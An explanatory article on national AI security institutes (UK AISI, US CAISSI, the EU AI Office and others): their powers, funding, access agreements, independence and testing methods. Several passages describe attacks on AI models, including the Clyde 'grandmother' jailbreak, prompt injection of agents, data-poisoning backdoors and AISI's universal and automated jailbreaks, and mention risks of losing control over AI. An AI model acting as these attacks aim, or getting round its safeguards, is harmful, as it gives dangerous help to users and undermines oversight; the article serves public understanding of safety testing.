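# National AI security bodies: how they find weaknesses in AI systems with other countries and limit high-risk uses

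## What is a national AI security body, and what counts as an AI vulnerability?

A national AI security body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI systems, advises on them or regulates them to reduce the risks these systems pose to people and to national security. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023. A year later, ten such bodies formed an international network. Typically, a team of government scientists gets access to a new AI model, sometimes before the public does, tries to make it do dangerous things, and reports the results to the developer and its own government. A few bodies can also order a company to make changes, but most cannot.

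The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The American body has had three names in three years and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" has been the US executive branch's official term for AI since September 2026.

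The AI models these bodies test are files of many billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the models on text, images and computer code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models.

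A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models count changes with each release, and governments have no common way of deciding. In *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, heise online reported that a June 2026 executive order sets up a classified benchmark for the US government's voluntary scheme with developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, is to test new models on it and tell developers, where it sees fit, which ones qualify.

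A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they add filters that scan what a user types and what the model produces. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still have the knowledge in its weights, so testers measure what a model can do separately from what it will do when asked.

An AI agent is a model with tools and a task. A chatbot returns text, while an agent can also run programs, browse websites, send messages and work through multi-step jobs with little supervision. Someone who tricks an agent may therefore cause it to delete a file or pay the wrong account, whereas a tricked chatbot only gives a bad answer.

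### Three meanings of "AI vulnerability"

Officials use "vulnerability" loosely. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes AISI as looking for "vulnerabilities in safeguards". In June 2025, CIO Dive quoted US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as wanting the American institute to find vulnerabilities in "systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", which could cover almost anything. Cybersecurity officials who talk about AI and vulnerabilities often mean flaws that an AI model has found in ordinary software. These three problems differ in who has to act and whether a repair is possible.

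An AI product contains a lot of conventional software, such as the website, the user database and the servers that run the model, and this software can have the same bugs as any other. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source code library, unrelated to the language model, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline while engineers fixed it. Weak protection for the file that holds the model's weights is also a conventional vulnerability, and anyone who steals a copy of that file has the model.

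A model can also misbehave when its infrastructure is sound. In April 2023, a user of Discord's chatbot Clyde, which ran on OpenAI's technology, asked it to play her late grandmother, a chemical engineer who at bedtime used to recite the steps for making napalm, and it complied. Security researchers call this kind of trick a jailbreak. The problem also includes behaviour that no user asked for. In a February 2025 statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a British minister raised the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

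In other cases, an AI system finds a weakness in someone else's product. In 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database engine that runs inside most phones and web browsers. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release. Strictly speaking, the vulnerability was in the database, and the model's ability to find it was a capability. An attacker with a similar tool could have kept the flaw secret and exploited it.

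Ordinary software flaws, whether in an AI company's servers or in a database that an agent has searched, can usually be traced to specific lines of code. An engineer rewrites those lines, checks that the attack no longer works and sends out an update. This can be slow, and some users never install the update, but the old attack always fails on a machine with a correct fix.

A jailbreak has no single faulty line of code that developers can correct. Clyde's napalm story came from the same weights as its harmless stories, and developers have no reliable way to remove only the unwanted part. They can train the model on examples of the trick or add a filter that detects it, but both remedies work best on requests similar to those the developer anticipated. A user can rephrase the request, switch languages or spread it over several messages, and a filter strict enough to catch every version would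 also block legitimate questions from chemistry students.

The practical question is then how much effort an attack takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts and that attempts are independent. A script that makes 10,000 attempts will get through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. If the developer cuts the failure rate to one in 100,000, the same script succeeds about 10% of the time. This improvement helps because extra attempts cost money and give the developer more chances to notice the attacker and close the account, but a patient attacker can still get through.

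Open-weight models make even this kind of hardening difficult. The developer can publish an improved version but cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without filters or train it to stop refusing requests.

Some cases fit more than one of these categories. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists searching for backdoors in adversary countries' AI systems among the center's tasks. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a system and that appears only on a certain trigger, such as a phrase or a date. In a model, it appears as misbehaviour but is caused by tampering, as in sabotaged software. Prompt injection also fits more than one category. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text carries them out. Training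 reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The developer can also restrict the agent's permissions, which is a conventional software fix.

### Four jobs a state can assign

A government that worries about these problems has four jobs to hand out:

- Testing: finding out what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold.
- Setting standards: agreeing on methods for testing or securing a model, which companies may adopt freely or a law may later require.
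- Coordinating the response to incidents: collecting reports, warning the people affected and getting a fix to them.
- Regulating: making binding rules and punishing those who break them.

Few bodies hold all four. In Britain, according to the government in December 2025, AISI tests leading models before and after release and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre works with AISI on cyber threats. Existing regulators make the rules, and they are supposed to judge AI by how people use it in a particular setting.

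The United States divides the work differently. According to NIST, CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified testing of capabilities that could threaten national security. NIST says it focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISSI also helps industry develop voluntary standards. In early December 2026, NIST was inviting comments, until 22 February 2027, on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. The NSA handles classified benchmarking. The order of June 2026, which the AI-law database AGORA records as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, also created a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury run it, according to heise online.

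The American institute never regulated AI, and Lutnick wanted to keep it that way. In May 2025, he said of AI models, "We're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The EU AI Office comes closest to combining the jobs, though it is not a national body. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It enforces rules, may test models itself and receives developers' reports of serious incidents, but separate European organisations write the formal technical standards.

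Because of this division, a tester that breaks a model's safeguards can tell the company and ministers, and perhaps publish its findings, but only a body with regulatory power can stop the company from releasing the model anyway.

### From "safety" to "security", "standards" and "measurement"

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Two days later the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute that week. In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian calls the British institute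 the world's first with public backing.

The UK's AI Safety Institute kept that name for about fifteen months. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name fitted the institute's focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government also gave the institute a criminal misuse team, in partnership with the Home Office.

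Thian saw the change as a shift from making AI reliable and ethical to fighting crime and security threats. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, saw AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of frontier models. It worried that these models' own cyber weaknesses could endanger national security.

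Both readings are partly right, but the change was smaller than the new name suggests. In a statement to Parliament ten days after Munich, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on risks that arise without any malicious user. In December 2025 the government was still funding research on loss of control over AI, through a programme called the Alignment Project.

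The United States followed in June 2025. Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order on returning to office that January, but the institute survived. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center stayed inside NIST, however, and kept testing models. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a continuation of the core mission under a new name. The network of government testers made a similar change in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,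 Evaluation and Science.

CAISI got its extra S because the US government changed its official term for AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had tried out the phrase at the UN General Assembly and then polled his social media followers. Of more than 50,000 votes, 65% favored it over "superior intelligence".

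The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that it does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations and contracts. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition for the new term.

For now, the order uses "superintelligence" to mean AI as US law already defines it, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, including a spam filter. AI researchers use the word for a so far hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Readers of federal documents from after September 2026 have to distinguish the two meanings, which the documents do not always make easy. On 6 December 2026 Giella, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion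 among federal agencies* (2026), found both "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence" on the websites of the State and Energy departments. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

### Why countries cooperate at all

Companies in a handful of countries, above all the United States and China, build the frontier models that people in nearly every country use. Most governments therefore depend on products whose makers they do not regulate and whose inner workings they have never seen. If testers in London find a jailbreak in a model, it will probably also work in Nairobi and Tokyo, because users there have a model with the same weights. One team's discovery can therefore save many others the work of finding the same jailbreak.

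Open-weight models give even the countries with the leading AI companies another reason to work with other governments. AISI found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On those figures, a government that keeps a closed model with dangerous hacking skills off the market gains perhaps half a year before people anywhere can download something comparable, and it would want other governments to use that time too. In the US, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and GLM-5.2 after its release in June.

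Cooperation is still selective. Kyle promised to test models "wherever they come from" but to share the research with "our allies". CAISI's remit is more openly competitive. NIST charges it with assessing adversaries' systems, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. Friendly governments can agree with CAISI on how to measure a model's hacking skills and still disagree with it about what the law should require.

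## What powers, money and independence do these bodies have?

Of the British, American and EU bodies, only the EU AI Office has a legal right to examine a model and the power to take it off the market. The British and American institutes test what companies agree to show them.

The design of these AI safety institutes dates from 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a brief by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. Their central job was testing models, supported by research, standards and international cooperation. The brief also reports critics' complaints that the institutes specialised too narrowly and might duplicate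 existing agencies.

### The UK institute

AISI has no statute of its own. It developed as a directorate, a team of civil servants inside a ministry, so ministers can rename it, move it or change its remit without asking Parliament. They have used this power twice. Kyle renamed it in 2025, and on 22 July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government broke up its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Responsibility for AISI passed to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that supports the Prime Minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). At the end of November, AISI's website still named DSIT.

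In its last annual report before the break-up, DSIT (2026) said AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. AISI recruits from the same small pool as the AI companies and pays less. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nevertheless lists bringing technical people into government among AISI's main achievements.

AISI's website gave its funding in 2025 as £66 million a year. The Budget of October 2026 added £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of a package that HM Treasury announced in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office mentions another £500 million, but that sum also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals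 and councils.

Money affects what a tester can find. An AI agent with more computing time can try more lines of attack, so a cheap test that ends without a break-in may have ended too early. AISI made this point in a July 2026 research briefing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI advised readers to interpret any estimate of a model's cyber risk alongside the computing budget used to produce it, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

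More money does not give AISI more authority. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but listed three things that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The last matters most because the company currently decides whether to release the model, even if AISI has looked at the same test results and concluded that it is unfit for release.

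### The US center

CAISI is an easy partner for companies because it sits inside NIST, which has little history of punishing anyone. But its duties are an awkward mix. NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI, yet it also tests those companies' models for national security risks and defends their products against foreign regulation. It is supposed to work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies to develop tests for threats it does not know well enough itself.

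The center is subject to political influence through the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency. When Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, Carvao (2025) noted a contradiction in the announcement, which called for the center to uphold national security standards without letting standards limit innovators. The center's leadership has also been unstable. In spring 2026, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was director for four days before the administration reportedly pushed him out, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Chris Fall replaced him.

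Public figures for the center's size are poor, and NIST's description of it includes neither a budget nor a head count. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in the 2024 financial year, less than a fifth of what AISI had in 2025. The comparison is rough because the $10 million figure is old and the center can also draw on the rest of NIST and on other agencies.

### The EU AI Office

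The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024 within its directorate-general for digital policy. Its powers come from the AI Act and formally belong to the Commission, so the Office's staff investigate and the Commission takes the binding decisions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, require access to a model for testing, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines.

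These powers are much stronger than those of AISI or CAISI, but the Act's duties begin only when a company places a model on the EU market, which it can do without the Office's approval. British testers, who have no such powers, may therefore see a model weeks before EU officials can require access to it.

The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission's website. Many of them do not supervise frontier models, because the Office also funds research and encourages European businesses to adopt AI. The Office buys some of its testing expertise from outside. In 2025 the Commission issued a €9.08 million tender for help assessing risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

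The Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission would impose any fine on an American developer, but it also negotiates trade with the United States and wants AI companies to invest in Europe, and it can weigh these aims against each other. As a modest counterweight, the Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can send the Office a formal alert about a model.

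### Smaller institutes, and China

Most other governments copied the British and American model on a smaller scale. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on software security. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada and Australia put theirs in their industry ministries. India chose a "hub and spoke" arrangement in which universities and other research bodies do much of the work. These institutes cannot force a developer to give them access to a model.

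South Korea and France depart from the pattern. The Korean institute is part of a state electronics research laboratory, and the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives it a legal basis. However, the science ministry, not the institute, has the power to investigate companies and order corrections. France's institute, INESIA, is a partnership of existing bodies and is not a separate legal entity. The economy ministry and the office that coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister jointly steer it.

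In February 2025, China announced a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of universities, laboratories and state-linked research institutes. It deals with foreign institutes but has no authority over companies. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has that authority, and since 2023 it has required developers of chatbots for the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Much of that assessment concerns political content, so it is a poor guide to how a similar check on hacking skills, for example, would work.

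| Body | Host and legal basis | Can it demand access? | Can it stop a product? | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Cabinet Office since July 2026; no statute | No | No | £66 million a year (2025); £120 million more in October 2026, per Hürriyet Daily News | Over 100 technical staff, per DSIT, July 2026 |
| US | NIST, in the Commerce Department; voluntary agreements | No | No | Up to $10 million (financial year 2024) | No figure on NIST's page |
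| EU | European Commission; AI Act | Yes, through the Commission | Yes, through the Commission | Part of the Commission's budget; €9.08 million tender for outside testing (2025) | More than 125 (2025) |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No | No | Within the host's budget | Host's staff and secondees |
| South Korea | State research laboratory; AI Basic Act | No; the science ministry can investigate | No; the ministry can order corrections | Within the host's budget | Host's staff |
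| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | No | No | S$50 million for the host centre (2022) | University researchers |
| Canada | Industry ministry | No | No | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Ministry staff and outside researchers |
| Australia | Industry ministry | No | No | A$29.9 million (2025) | Ministry staff |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | No | No | Part of the mission's budget | Partner institutions' researchers |
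| France | Partnership steered by the defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry | No | No | Members' budgets | Members' staff |
| China | Coalition of research bodies | No; the internet regulator can | No; the internet regulator can | Members' budgets | Members' staff |

### How access agreements work

An access agreement is usually a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of intentions that neither side could enforce in court. Typically, the developer tells the institute about an upcoming release and gives the institute's testers access to the model over the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The testers work until a date that depends on the developer's launch plans and send the developer their findings. The developer then decides whether to strengthen its safeguards, delay the launch or go ahead.

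The American institute signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios, the new agreements allow the government to evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research with the companies. The department also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI action plan. So a new administration changed the terms of testing without a change in the law, and a later one could do the same.

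Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer was among the five companies. The institute can download an open-weight model after its release, but a warning then comes too late, so agreements before release would be most useful for these models. The Chinese companies that publish many of the best ones have little reason to sign an agreement with an American agency that describes their products as an adversary's.

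British agreements tend to cover more ground. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, described a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. The UK government also has broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, each containing a commitment to work with AISI. These memoranda cover safety testing as well as subjects such as investment in Britain and the use of the companies' products in public services. When the government seeks candid answers from a company about a model, it may therefore also be hoping to buy that model.

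### Would compulsion work better?

Leading developers voluntarily agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had still not given the British institute access before release. Access improved after that, and Beaumont says developers keep coming back because the tests are rigorous and reproducible. That motive is plausible, since companies get free expert testing and learn of flaws before criminals do.

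The arrangement failed its hardest test so far in September 2026, when the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI had no legal right to demand access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that access returned after 17 days.

A British law requiring access would have had limited effect here. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in Britain's rules, but also notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. A company under pressure from Washington could then comply with both governments by launching later in Britain, and AISI would still be waiting for access. Such a law would work better when a company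 finds testing inconvenient than when a foreign government has told it to refuse.

A statute could also set minimum terms for testing between crises. At present, a developer can choose how long the testers get and which version of the model they see, and a statute could cover both. The EU's experience will be useful evidence, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

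### One body or two

Some British campaigners want AISI to become the regulator. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposes turning it into an independent body with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. One argument for this is that very few experts can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and a second public body would have to compete with AISI for them. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, adds that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but has no way to respond if the developer declines.

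The objection to letting one office both test AI models and fine their developers is that companies may show it less. A company that gives testers an unfinished model with some safeguards switched off is handing over evidence of its own product's faults. The British government has so far kept testing and enforcement separate, as South Korea did when it left investigations to a ministry. The EU gave both jobs to one office, which now has to persuade developers to be open with it even though it can fine them.

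A middle option would keep AISI as the tester and give someone else the power to act on its findings. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says the UK may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, and mentions interim powers for ministers as one option. Separating testing from enforcement seems a better fit for what AISI already does well. It would only partly protect the working relationship between AISI's engineers and the companies', because developers would know that a bad result could reach whoever holds those powers.

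*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability from political theory with three conditions: someone can observe the conduct, a competent body can require an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. Rost judges that the US Food and Drug Administration meets all three for medical devices because it sees evidence before approval and can order a recall afterwards. Voluntary testing of AI models lets a government observe some of a company's conduct and, if the company is willing, get some explanation of it, but gives the testers no power to impose consequences.

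### A ministry or an intelligence agency as host

Testers who study weapons and cyberattacks need secret information. A spy agency knows what hostile states are attempting and already has secure buildings and staff with security clearance. Britain put its National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. Doing the same with AI testers has a drawback, because they also need to publish methods, hire academics quickly and work with foreign scientists, and secrecy makes all of this harder.

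Britain and the United States both placed their main institute under a civilian host and let intelligence agencies help. Britain has kept close ties between the two, and Beaumont came to AISI from GCHQ. The United States separated them more by leaving classified benchmarking to the NSA. As a result, on the most sensitive questions, a company may now deal mainly with an intelligence agency whose tests outsiders cannot check.

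AISI's openness has had at least one benefit. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, independent evaluators and several other national institutes, including in the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect. They argue that Britain is well placed to act as an honest broker on technical questions because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. It would be harder for an institute inside GCHQ to claim that role.

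An AI security body in a civilian department can still have close ties to the head of government. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung then became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. AISI's findings therefore reach the Prime Minister quickly. But the Cabinet Office, which now houses AISI, also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, and a minister responsible for both could be unhappy with a damaging test result.

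### The charge of capture

Capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to watch. AISI and CAISSI are unusually exposed to it because the companies they test control so much of what they need. A developer that dislikes a report can give testers less time with its next model without explaining why, and the testers know this when they write.

People also move between AI companies and the government institutes. Leung worked at OpenAI before joining AISI, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left government in 2025 and joined Anthropic. Such moves are hard to avoid because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A rule against hiring them would leave governments with less knowledgeable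 testers.

AI companies have also begun to commit resources, though so far to a related project. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News reports that the government is contributing £100 million, so the companies could provide twice as much as the state to a lab that studies one of the main dangers of their own products.

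Another worry is who controls publication. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told Burnham on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Some redaction is reasonable, since a report on a safeguard can also show people how to defeat it. But readers cannot tell whether a given redaction protected the public or the company.

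AISI replies that its close relations with AI companies produce results it would not get otherwise. Beaumont reports that AISI's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of forbidden request. AISI also worked with Anthropic on the largest study to date of how tampered training data can plant a backdoor. An outsider with an ordinary customer account could have found some of the jailbreaks, but experiments on training data need computing power and expertise that AI companies have in abundance. A developer is also more likely to fix a flaw promptly if its engineers already work with the people reporting it.

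This is good evidence that cooperation gets flaws fixed. It is weaker evidence of independence, because it comes from AISI itself and covers cases in which the company and the testers wanted the same thing. A finding that would force a company to delay a launch would be a harder test of independence.

AISI has at least been willing to say uncomfortable things about the industry. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warns that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A body captured by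 the industry would be unlikely to volunteer that. Still, the warning was about the whole field, and AISI, which has no legal duty to publish, released it because the Prime Minister asked.

### Where Britain's frontier AI law stands

The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. In a reply to a parliamentary committee, summarised in SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation, said a consultation would follow shortly, and promised to put AISI "on a statutory footing". The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. Such a statute would make AISI harder for ministers to abolish or rename, but companies could still refuse to work with it, as they can now.

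On 18 November 2026, more than two years after the election, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Britain had no such law. It called for one granting powers to demand access, to verify companies' safety claims independently and to restrict or halt deployment. It also wanted developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm.

Ministers have been less specific. "We will legislate wherever necessary," AI Minister Kanishka Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October. The announcement names only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers. The government is considering whether to use it to address AI risks, including how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. That could give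 officials better information about failures, but the bill would be an odd way to decide whether a developer may release a model.

On 30 November Burnham took a stronger tone. He told MPs that humans must remain in control of AI, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and proposed four principles for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. In the exchange that Byrne published, Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the AI companies' laboratories, which would give them a better view than AISI has today but also bring them even closer to the people they were checking. The Prime Minister's Office announced no frontier AI bill that day. It said Burnham had asked the companies to be transparent and had offered them AISI's help in evaluating their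 models.

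## How do government testers find weaknesses in an AI model?

Government testers choose a harm that worries them, get access to a model and try to bring the harm about under controlled conditions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes this work in detail. It pools two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems, the newest from October 2025. AISI left out the names of models and companies, so the report shows how the field changed but not which product had which weakness.

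### Choosing a threat and getting access

Testers start from a particular harm, because "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague a question to test. They work out what someone would need to cause that harm. A person trying to make a dangerous virus, for example, would need scientific knowledge, a workable laboratory procedure and a way to find out why an experiment failed. Testers can then measure how much a model helps with each.

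State testers can also draw on what governments know about national security threats. In October 2024, AISI gave this as a reason for states to run their own tests. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models. That was a sensible use of a small team, but general ability is an imperfect guide to risk, because a slightly weaker model with poor safeguards may be more useful to a criminal.

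The version of the model that the developer provides also affects what testers can learn. They can find out what the model knows by testing it with its safeguards off, and turn the safeguards on to see how much of that knowledge a member of the public could extract. AISI often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples), and lists this as one reason its results may understate what a model can do.

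### Measuring what a model can do

The cheapest kind of capability evaluation (a test of what a model can do) is an exam. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry and kept them private, which makes the answers less likely to end up in a model's training data. Human experts, most of them with doctorates, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models were scoring 60% higher than the biology experts, or about 61%.

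Passing an exam does not prove that someone can do laboratory work, so AISI also asks models to write full experimental procedures. Other AI models mark these on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that an essential component is missing. AISI had some of the procedures carried out in a real laboratory to check that the marks were reliable. Models first wrote workable procedures in late 2024.

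A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so AISI normally runs each task ten times. It calculates the success rate on each task, then averages these rates across all tasks. It also reports a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. In a hypothetical test with 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error would be 4 points, so a 3-point gap between two models would be weak evidence that one is better.

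AISI tests hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to reach a hidden piece of text. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone early in a security career. By 2025 they completed half. That year AISI also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which normally requires a person with ten or more years of experience. AISI also measured the length of hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to finish them. The length that models could handle with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months, and in 2026 AISI found that it was doubling faster.

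All these scores depend partly on the testers. Agents work inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. AISI spent two weeks improving one scaffold, which raised a leading model's success on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, AISI's best scaffold needed only about 13% of the text budget that an ordinary one did. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability.

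### Breaking the safeguards

Next, testers turn the safeguards on and pose as attackers. This is red-teaming, an authorised attempt to make a system fail so that someone can fix it. AISI's specialists look mainly for universal jailbreaks, and by December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

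However, the effort needed to break a system varied widely. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

That is real progress, but it comes from only two systems and from the type of misuse that companies defend against most heavily. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems, and AISI often found it much easier to get forbidden answers on subjects other than biology. Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI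 attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences.

Hours of expert labour may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool would be limited less by expertise than by computing costs and how quickly the developer noticed.

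Open-weight models, whose users can remove such safeguards, need a different defence. One idea is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight models that work with proteins and reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective and selective. But the effect might not last if someone later fine-tuned the model.

### Measuring how much a model helps a novice

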